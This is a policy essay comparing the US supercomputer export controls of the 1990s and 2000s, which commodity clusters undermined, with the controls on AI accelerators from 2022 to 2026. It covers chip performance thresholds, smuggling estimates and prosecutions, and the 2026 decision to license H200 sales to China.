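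US officials struggled to inspect supercomputers exported to China. A Senate subcommittee's Republican majority reported in January 1998 that officials had not checked any supercomputers in China, either before licensing or after shipment. China allowed no visits until it signed an agreement with the United States that year. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections. Some of those computers were by then too slow to need control, but he said Chinese authorities had refused access to the advanced ones. The checks therefore gave the US government little information about how Chinese buyers used their machines, and the backlog is not evidence of either misuse or compliance.

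Some earlier checks had also been of doubtful quality. Johnston cites a 1994 study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which found that embassies often sent unsupervised foreign nationals to verify equipment and that the responsible officials lacked technical training. The Clinton administration agreed that it needed access to computers in China but considered repeat visits to every site a waste of effort.

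### Why the threshold kept rising

The tier 3 level rose again and again, and the last steps were the largest.

| In force from | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August 2000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
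| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Exporters still needed a license to sell computers below these levels for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work. All of these limits are tiny by today's standards. One H100 chip performs more than 10,000 times as many operations per second as the 2001 limit allowed, though on numbers with fewer bits.

In 1993, industry focused its argument on ordinary workstations, which had become fast enough to count as supercomputers. Sun complained that it was losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean companies outside CoCom. Stephen Bryen, who favored tighter controls, called the looser rules a "prescription for proliferation".

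Before the 1996 change, companies arguing against controls cited a Cray supercomputer that India had tried to buy in 1990. The sale collapsed in 1993 after a long license review, and by then India had built its own machine, which it sold in competition with Cray. Supporters of controls argued that the delay had held back India's nuclear weapons work and that no foreign rival had taken the sale, since India had to build the computer itself. Both sides could be right, because a control can delay a weapons program and still create a competitor. In 1997, the House National Security Committee's majority challenged the 7,000 level, arguing that much slower computers mattered for security.

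In 1999, a desktop computer with an Intel Pentium III scored about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the next year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) concluded that computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were too common to control. The Pentagon accepted the increase in the licensing limit but insisted on keeping the lower military limit and rejected automatic increases in line with the market. Weeks earlier, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox had reported that China was getting around the controls and using American computers for military purposes.

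The Bureau of Export Administration cited only technological progress for the increase to 20,000. With the next increase, to 28,000, it also dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers. The reason it gave in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) was that agencies no longer thought computers with eight processors were harder to obtain or assemble than those with four.

The Bureau of Export Administration justified the January 2001 increase by citing the wide availability of computers, including clusters of ordinary ones. The outgoing administration said it would have preferred to end most hardware controls. Colin Powell, the incoming secretary of state, took a similar view. Wagner reports in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* that Powell told senators other countries would sell the machines if America did not. The GAO agreed that MTOPS was outdated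 but criticized the administration for not explaining its increases in 2000 or accounting for clustering in them.

McLoughlin and Fergusson report a more basic criticism from the GAO, that officials raised the limits because computers were available, without working out which military uses they needed to prevent at each level. These two standards could differ widely. The designers of the F-22 fighter, for example, used a 958-MTOPS Cray, which was slower than a 1999 Pentium III desktop. However, a fast computer was not enough to give a country such a weapon. Reliable simulation of a nuclear explosion also needs data from real tests, which few countries have, so a fast computer helped Russia or China more than a country without test data.

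The commercial stakes are harder to judge. In the early 1990s an industry-backed council estimated that controls on these computers cost American companies $640 million in sales. By fiscal 2004, all license applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totaled only $35 million, partly because the higher thresholds had removed most sales from the licensing system.

The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the performance of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. Congress still kept the 1997 law, and in May 2003 the House rejected an attempt to repeal its computer provisions by 217 votes to 207.

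## Why did clusters of ordinary computers defeat the thresholds?

The MTOPS limits followed what a manufacturer could build into one computer. Anyone who needed more computing power could buy many small computers, none of which required a license, and connect them. By 2000 these commodity clusters were faster than any single computer an American company could sell to a Chinese, Russian or Indian buyer without a license.

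### How a cluster works

Each computer in a cluster keeps its own processor, memory and operating system. An ordinary network such as Ethernet links them, and free software available on the internet, such as Parallel Virtual Machine, passes messages between them. A programmer divides the problem into parts and gives one to each computer. The computers work at the same time, exchanging intermediate results as needed, until one of them can assemble the answer.

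The exchange limits how useful a cluster is. Roughly,

time per step = work ÷ (number of computers × speed of each) + time spent exchanging data

Suppose one computer needs 100 seconds for each step of a calculation, and splitting the step among several computers adds 5 seconds for them to exchange data. Twenty computers finish a step in 10 seconds, ten times as fast as one. A hundred computers take 6 seconds, so five times the hardware gives less than twice the speed. But if the computers don't need to exchange data, a hundred of them are a hundred times as fast as one.

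*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, found that clusters did well at image analysis and at ray tracing, which computes how light falls on objects in a picture, but badly at weather prediction, where each region depends on its neighbors. Their networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated parallel computer. In tests compiled by an Intel researcher, few programs ran much faster on more than about 12 machines, though Intel sold integrated supercomputers and had an interest in that result. In a simulation by another group, 256 workstations outran a 16-processor Cray on a model of air pollution in Los Angeles, but only with a much better network and software than most clusters had.

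Export officials could license only what crossed the border, which in this case was a shipment of ordinary computers. The buyer assembled them into a supercomputer later, in its own building. Goodman and colleagues reasoned that a collection of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable part, and most clusters had no part that anyone could easily control.

Countries that had trouble buying supercomputers were already building their own from parts. In 1986 India's weather bureau installed a Cray under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers disliked such conditions and the price of foreign machines, so they built their own with microprocessors that Western companies sold openly. Their Param 8600, introduced in 1992, combined 64 processors and had a peak speed of 1.5 billion operations per second. Chinese and Russian institutes built machines the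 same way. Such projects still needed engineers to design circuit boards and fast links, which a cluster avoided by connecting finished computers over a network.

### A threshold between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues also worked out when a threshold makes sense at all. There must be important security problems that only a fast computer can solve, and a country of concern with the scientists and weapons programs to work on them. Otherwise there is no reason for a control. The computers must also have features that make control practical, or officials have no means of enforcing it. Together these premises define a range:

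fastest uncontrollable computer < threshold < least computer the application needs

The lower bound is the most powerful computer that a determined buyer can get despite the controls, either by buying it from a dealer or by having its own engineers build it. A threshold below that burdens exporters without stopping the buyer. The upper bound is the least powerful computer on which a worrying application is still useful, and a threshold above that lets through the computer the control was meant to block. The lower bound rises as faster computers reach the market, while the upper bound for any given problem falls as programmers find better methods. These changes close the gap between the bounds, and only new, more demanding applications can reopen it.

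To find the lower bound, the study looked at how hard it was to keep track of each model. The hardest to track were small, cheap computers sold in large numbers through dealers. Manufacturers estimated that they would lose track of a model after anywhere from about 200 to several thousand units. Easy upgrades made tracking harder. In 1994, for example, Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 and the 18-processor version for $1.2 million, and a customer could upgrade the first to the second without the company's help. The study assumed that such a model became uncontrollable about two years after its release, once there was a second-hand market.

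On this basis, Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They found a group of weapons research applications that started at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defense against anti-ship missiles, that started at about 10,000. The levels the government chose for its country tiers in January 1996 match these two figures. But the study also forecast that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Ordinary multiprocessor computers would thus exceed the starting levels of both groups within five years, even without clusters.

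The study accepted that clusters were uncontrollable but deliberately left them out of the lower bound, because a cluster was useful for fewer tasks than an integrated computer with the same theoretical speed. Using the best cluster to set the threshold would have lifted controls on integrated machines that could do far more. The study called for further work on networked computers and warned that they would remain a problem for export policy.

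Goodman and Wolcott, working with Patrick Homer, later concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to name an extremely important application that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively and that a realistic control would severely delay. The Commerce Department's announcement of the study, which Young (1998) copied in *HPC Report*, listed the networking of smaller systems among the main challenges to controls.

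The upper bound was also uncertain, because the government had worked out which performance levels mattered for nuclear weapons but not for other applications, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had asked the US security agencies which countries could use such levels of performance productively, and received few answers.

### The audit of December 2000

In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the system for controlling exports of these computers was "ineffective". The license limit for tier 3 countries such as China, Russia and India was then 28,000 MTOPS, but clusters of freely available parts had reached about 70,000. The Commerce Department's technical advisers had reported that figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had confirmed it the following February. Livermore's analysts warned that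 ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

Under the MTOPS formula, it took few computers to pass the thresholds. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processors scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. If each computer had one processor scoring 3,500, and each computer after the first counted at 75 percent of its score, 11 computers would pass the license limit and 27 would pass 70,000. Goodman and colleagues considered 75 percent too optimistic for all but the most easily divided problems, but even at half that efficiency, about 50 computers would reach 70,000. Livermore estimated that connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

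GAO printed a photograph of such a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India. It also described a second, unnamed Indian facility that advertised a new design built from clusters of workstations. That facility was on the Commerce Department's Entities List, which imposed extra licensing on buyers who might divert goods to work on weapons of mass destruction or missiles. GAO did not show that either cluster had done weapons work, but the listed facility could offer the kind of machine that licensing was supposed to keep from it. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a congressional committee reported in 1999 that users in China were also clustering less powerful computers to gain speed.

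Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in countries such as China and India knew how to build clusters, but that running one was harder. A computer center has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data among processors, disks, networks and archives. Supercomputer manufacturers supplied software for this, while the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of it by hand. Livermore officials thought this would be less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labor was cheap.

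Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, less than half the score of the best clusters. A cluster could not necessarily run them all, because two computers with the same score could differ greatly on a particular problem. No single MTOPS threshold could be right both for work that divided well among computers and for work that did not. For the first kind, the uncontrollable level was already far above the legal threshold, and the gap between that level and what military applications needed had closed. Clusters made little difference to the second kind, so a license requirement could still deny buyers something useful.

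The Commerce and Defense Departments generally accepted the technical findings but rejected GAO's call for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter. When GAO asked for evidence of those studies, the departments provided none. The next limit, 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, was above the cluster level GAO had reported.

### Twelve ideas for repair

An appendix to the audit lists twelve possible remedies, five of which would have changed how officials set the limit. Commerce's advisory committee had studied the first three of these in the table, and the other two came from laboratories and outside experts.

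| Proposed basis for the limit | How it would work | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processors | License computers with, for example, eight or more | Experts disagreed on what counts as one processor, and a count was no more accurate than MTOPS |
| Power dissipation | Compare watts per MTOPS with the size of the box | Equally fast computers could score differently because of their cases, power supplies or disks |
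| Linpack, a standard speed test | License computers above a given test result | The result varied with the operating system, and designers could work around the test |
| Sales | Set the limit at a multiple of the speed of mass-produced processors, or release models after several hundred domestic sales | Sales data might be unreliable and had no connection with security |
| Top500 list of the fastest computers | License any computer fast enough to reach a chosen rank | A speed test still decided the rank, and buyers could combine computers below it |

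Supporters of the Top500 idea pointed out that anyone could check the test and that the limit would move with the technology. GAO recorded no specific objection to the idea, but the industry's general doubts about benchmarks also applied to it.

The sixth idea was to fit each exported computer with a device that would report back to the United States. This required the buyer's cooperation, and American manufacturers feared that customers would buy elsewhere. An owner could also tamper with the device when nobody was watching. Officials at the national laboratories and the Department of Energy also said remote monitoring could not reveal which application a computer was running.

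A simpler proposal was to rate each computer at the highest speed it could reach after upgrades. A machine with four processor slots would need a license for four processors even if the exporter shipped it with one. This would have covered the Chinese buyers who added processor boards after delivery, but not those who connected whole computers. Faster replacement chips would also have made the original rating obsolete.

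Officials could instead raise the threshold to whatever a cluster could achieve, which was then about 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. Livermore's analysts argued that this would at least make the rules consistent and force the government to acknowledge its actual exposure. Critics doubted that officials could calculate such a level reliably. The threshold would also have to keep rising indefinitely, because each new generation of processors makes a cluster of the same size faster.

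Two other proposals concerned the components of a cluster. One was to lock military software so that it ran only on authorized machines or destroyed itself if someone tampered with it. Most of the officials and company representatives GAO interviewed thought that secrecy rules and export controls already protected the software that mattered, and that nobody could control the rest, since Linux was free to download and Microsoft sold Windows in huge numbers. A Pentagon official disagreed in part, noting that some commercial programs stopped working without a new key from the vendor each year. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a February 2001 report in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, also judged software controls more reliable than MTOPS.

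The other option was to control the switches and interface cards that connect computers. These were cheap, and companies in many countries made them, so American rules alone could not restrict the supply. Only the most advanced proprietary equipment seemed controllable, because its buyers still depended on the vendor.

The Pentagon was also considering a limit based on how quickly data moved between a computer's processor and its main memory. This would single out traditional supercomputers, which could solve problems that clusters could not. Industry experts estimated the market for these machines at only about 300 a year. The limit would not restrict clusters, and the Pentagon had not finished developing it.

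The last proposal was to accept that fast computing would spread and to prepare military countermeasures. The Commerce Department replied that the best countermeasure was continued American access to good computers. The Defense Department said it already assessed foreign threats, but GAO found that none of the studies then under way covered clusters built from unlicensed computers.

Outside experts also disagreed about whether to replace the measure or abandon it. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, considered every hardware measure inadequate and wanted to end these controls. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none.

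### The 2006 formula

The government chose a narrower control. In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the previous December. The new formula multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight and adds up the results:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the processor's peak rate, in teraflops, for calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor can apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits many scientific calculations. The bureau chose the weights to approximate the difference in real performance between the two kinds of machine across a range of applications. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

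A computer made only of vector processors reached the limit at about 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9), while one made only of ordinary processors could be three times as fast, reaching it at 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3). A mixed computer with 0.5 teraflops of vector speed and 1 teraflops of ordinary speed scored 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, exactly at the limit.

The old formula had obscured this distinction because it counted the operations on short numbers that ordinary microprocessors used for sound and video, which overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. If one MTOPS is treated as roughly a million floating-point operations per second, as Goodman and colleagues suggested, the change from 190,000 MTOPS raised the limit about thirteenfold for ordinary computers but only a little more than fourfold for vector machines.

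The bureau acknowledged that clusters had forced the change. It wrote that the 0.75 level reflected computing capacity already available abroad, and cited the Chinese commodity clusters on the Top500 list as an example. China had shown it could assemble such systems, so the United States stopped requiring licenses for comparable commercial ones.

Export controls still covered the most specialized computers, including vector machines and clusters that used a manufacturer's proprietary technology. Technology and source code for developing or producing computers had a lower limit, 0.1 weighted teraflops for tier 3 countries. A tier 3 buyer that needed a license still had to sign a security safeguard plan, and exporters still had to report sales of the most powerful machines after shipment. The advance notices required by the 1997 law had already lost their purpose, because from March 2001, according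 to the White House (2006), any computer fast enough to need a notice also needed a license.

Wassenaar members have since raised the 0.75 limit several times as processors have become faster.

### Did the controls still buy time?

Imperfect controls can still be useful, and the case for these controls is strongest for specialized machines. Livermore found that commodity clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best integrated parallel computers. Commerce's technical advisers and a Defense Department official said that clusters might be impractical for problems that could not be divided and for battlefield uses that needed very fast answers. The Commerce Department saw no particular difficulty in enforcing controls on the most advanced models because few companies made them, and in small numbers, according to its report *High Performance Computers* (2002). But the government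 did not say which applications depended on these machines, which weakens this argument. President Clinton's August 2000 report to Congress mentioned a small number but did not identify them.

In fiscal 2001 the Commerce Department approved 32 licenses for these computers, worth $96.9 million, and refused one, worth $767,000. It returned another 39 applications, mostly because the exporter did not need a license. These numbers leave out any buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal, but they suggest that by then the system mainly supervised sales.

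It is harder to establish whether the controls delayed foreign supercomputing. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a country of concern had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. They expected anyone who evaded an effective control to pay more, wait longer and do without the manufacturer's help. Foreign builders lagged behind American companies by months or years, but not only because of export rules. Chip manufacturers gave technical information to their largest customers first, which would have slowed a small foreign laboratory even without export controls.

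Most of the delay in using clusters probably came from the work of running them, which the controls did not increase. A license refusal could set back a buyer of vector machines much more, since a cluster of office computers was a poor substitute. Nobody measured either effect. In 1998 GAO recommended that the Defense Department find out how countries of concern used these computers and at what performance levels, but the department had still not done so when GAO reported again in December 2000.

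## Are AI chips easier to control than the computers of the 1990s?

Very few companies can make AI accelerators, which gives export officials one clear advantage they didn't have with the processors used in commodity clusters. How much this helps depends on how many chips a buyer needs, what the buyer could use instead, and whether anyone can track a chip after its first sale.

| | Computers around 2000 | AI accelerators in 2026 |
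|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many computer makers, using mass-market processors sold everywhere | A few designers, nearly all dependent on TSMC |
| Price | One or two thousand dollars for a desktop computer | Tens of thousands of dollars per chip |
| Substitutes | Almost any other recent processor | Slower Chinese chips in limited supply |
| Number needed | 11 computers to pass the license limit for China | About 32,000 H100s to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
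| Foreign alternatives | Plentiful | Mainly Huawei |

The 11 computers exceeded a legal limit, while the 32,000 accelerators are for a very large training run, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. But a university could buy 11 computers from a local dealer, whereas 32,000 accelerators cost around a billion dollars and fill a large building.

### Where the supply chain is narrow

An accelerator goes through four main stages. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A factory, usually TSMC's, prints the design on silicon wafers and cuts them into pieces called dies. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Finally, a packaging plant, often TSMC's again, mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a common base. A shortage at any stage limits the total:

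finished chips = the smallest of (dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

A control on memory can hold back even a country that makes its own processors, because a company with enough dies for a million accelerators but enough memory for 400,000 can finish only 400,000. Commodity clusters had no comparable part for officials to control.

Chip design has become less concentrated since Nvidia held more than 90 percent of the market. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. But TPUs depend on TSMC and the same memory makers as Nvidia's chips, so competition among designers has done little to increase the number of companies at the later stages of production.

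China is trying to build the whole chip supply chain at home. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B accelerators in 2024, when Chinese buyers legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2025 IFP, a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, cited an estimate that the 910B's successor, the 910C, had about 60 percent of the H100's speed at inference. Chinese factories can probably make processor dies in large numbers in 2026, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish. Domestic memory production may ease that shortage in 2027 and 2028.

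Chinese developers have preferred American chips when they could get them. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, only two used Chinese chips in training, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Under US law, a foreign alternative undermines a control if it is of comparable quality and available in sufficient quantity. IFP judged that there were too few 910Cs to meet this test.

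Controls at these narrow points have had gaps, though. Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies from TSMC in violation of US rules, enough for about a million 910Cs at two dies per chip. TSMC was the most concentrated point in the chain, but control there still depended on TSMC knowing who its customer was. The United States has since required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. News of planned HBM controls also came out almost six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

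### The 2022 rule and the links between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 restrictions on AI chips targeted the practice that had defeated the MTOPS limits, combining many commodity chips into one machine. The new control covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure that later became TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a limit set out in Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Commodity clusters had suffered from slow connections, so a limit on connection speed should have made chips harder to combine.

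Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed at AI calculations but cut the speed of the link between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Developers could still train large models on H800s by arranging the work so that the chips exchanged less data. Chinese companies could buy H800s for nearly seven months, according to IFP. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used chips of this kind to train its best-known models.

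The 2022 rule also covered clusters. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (KPMG, 2022). The definition applied no matter who assembled the chips, and an exporter needed a license for even weaker chips if it knew they were going into such a system in China. The MTOPS limits had let buyers purchase the parts for a cluster, but such a purchase could now be illegal because of what the buyer planned to build.

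The difficulty was finding out what the buyer planned. In 2025 three Chinese companies ordered about 1.3 million of another Nvidia chip, the H20. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one system would reach the supercomputer limit, so the buyers would have had to spread the order over some 500 datacenters to stay below it. IFP argued that this was implausible and that the size of the order alone should have made Nvidia investigate. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it that exporting H20s would violate the rule. Officials could draw that conclusion from an order for 1.3 million chips, but an order for 3,000 would have given them much less evidence.

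### The 2023 rule and performance density

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link speed from its definition of a controlled chip and introduced performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The area covers only the advanced silicon that does the computing. Bureau of Industry and Security officials said the density measure would stop buyers from getting around the limit by buying more, smaller datacenter chips. The thresholds for datacenter chips formed two categories.

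| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strictest | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Second | 1,600 or more, but under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An exporter could send chips in the second category to China if it notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days. This procedure was much like the ten-day notices of the 1997 supercomputer law. Chips for gaming and other uses outside datacenters were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

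The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is 19.4. If a designer divided it into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, which is below the main limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4 and the chips would remain in the strictest category. To avoid that category, the designer has to use a large piece of expensive silicon for relatively little computing power.

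Nvidia did this with the H20, which uses the same die as the H100 with much of its computing capacity disabled. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2. It therefore falls outside both categories. Nvidia could not have raised the TPP much on a single die, because the density limit drops to 1.6 once TPP reaches 2,400. Even a die of about 858 square millimeters, the largest a lithography machine can print, would have a density of 2.8 at that TPP.

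It takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak speed of one H100. The three Chinese companies' H20 order was worth more than $16 billion, or about $12,300 per chip, so they would have paid around $82,000 for the equivalent of an H100. That is perhaps two or three times the price of an actual H100. The order would still have supplied the equivalent of almost 200,000 H100s, so the density rule made substitution expensive but still possible for a rich buyer.

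Inference carried no such penalty. Its speed often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory, than on how fast the chip calculates, and neither threshold measured bandwidth. IFP found the H20 about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference and proposed adding memory bandwidth to the rules.

### How many chips reached China anyway?

Smuggling is a simpler way around all of these thresholds. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled chips into China that year. Later estimates are far higher. The table compares the 2025 CNAS study with Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and with a calculation by the newsletter ChinaTalk that Epoch AI describes.

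| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales within China. For the export estimate, it added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations to have been smuggled, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undiscovered cases. For the sales estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number each might sell in a year. The export method gave a median of 530,000 and the sales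 method 700,000.

Both methods rely heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had probably detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For 2024, it assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The three estimates are also not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

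Two cases, one involving the server maker Super Micro and the other a Singaporean company called Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list. Neither has gone to trial. One of the cases that ended in a plea deal was much smaller, involving 1,776 H100s.

Customs records offer a separate check. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often record the same trade differently, and the records don't show which goods account for the gap. Still, the gap is roughly $3 billion, which would buy about 100,000 accelerators at around $30,000 each. Other records cover only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million,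 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two higher estimates of China's total, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 2.7 million figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, and the smuggled share of that total would be about a quarter.

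### Dummy servers and the Megaspeed case

The largest prosecution shows how smugglers can deceive manufacturers and inspectors. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers worth billions of dollars to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the defendants sold through a pass-through company, forged documents and set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. Epoch AI notes that the pass-through company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China.

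Megaspeed, which runs datacenters in Southeast Asia, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. This left some 50,000 chips unaccounted for, most of them probably from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI allowed that possibly none of these chips went to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

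On December 8, 2026, prosecutors connected the two cases by charging a Chinese citizen, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring with Liaw and another original defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. According to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026), prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part.

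The new charges also affect the smuggling estimates. In April, Epoch AI believed that Megaspeed and the pass-through company were separate and had different suppliers, so it added their chips together. If some of the servers in the Super Micro case were for Megaspeed, the list may count them twice.

Huang testified to a Senate committee that Nvidia found diversion hard to control because the chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer". Silicon Graphics could have identified a Russian weapons laboratory from a public directory, but a company that sells a server to a dealer may never learn who receives it. BIS lacks the staff to follow every chip. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget of about $55 million. It recommended more money for BIS, notices of resale, and software that would let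 owners prove where their chips were.

### The decision to sell H200s

Until January 15, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licenses to send chips much faster than the H20 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but more and faster memory, meets both conditions.

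The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States, so if a million H200s were shipped for American use, at most 500,000 could go to China and Macau. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. Chips resold through third countries and chips for Chinese companies' datacenters abroad still face a presumption of refusal.

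The buyer also has to screen remote users, and the exporter must list any from China or seven other places. These conditions are much lighter than the safeguard plans of the 1990s, and they are aimed at buyers that rent out their chips. If a Chinese company buys H200s to train its own models, a list of its remote customers is little help in finding out how it uses the chips.

Nvidia soon prepared to use the new route. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) cites a March report that Nvidia was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers.

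The H200 rule resembles the increases in the MTOPS limits, but the reason was different. Officials raised the MTOPS limit in 2000 because buyers could already get equivalent computers elsewhere. In 2026 BIS justified the H200 rule as a way to protect American leadership in AI, and did not argue that China could obtain equivalent chips without American help. The rule is therefore better evidence of how long a government will maintain a control than of whether the control could work.

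### How far does the precedent apply?

The best argument that AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s is that a buyer cannot assemble a substitute from uncontrolled parts. Commodity clusters were cheap and legal to build. Smuggled AI chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, the buyer risks losing the shipment, and the total number smuggled remains limited. Even counting Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned only about 8 or 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that chip bans, rather than a lack of money, held his company back.

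But the few companies that make accelerators now make them by the million. According to Goodman and colleagues, computer manufacturers lost track of a model once it reached a few thousand units, and Broadcom alone shipped far more accelerators than that in one quarter of 2026. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so smugglers could divert a constant share and still deliver far more computing power each year.

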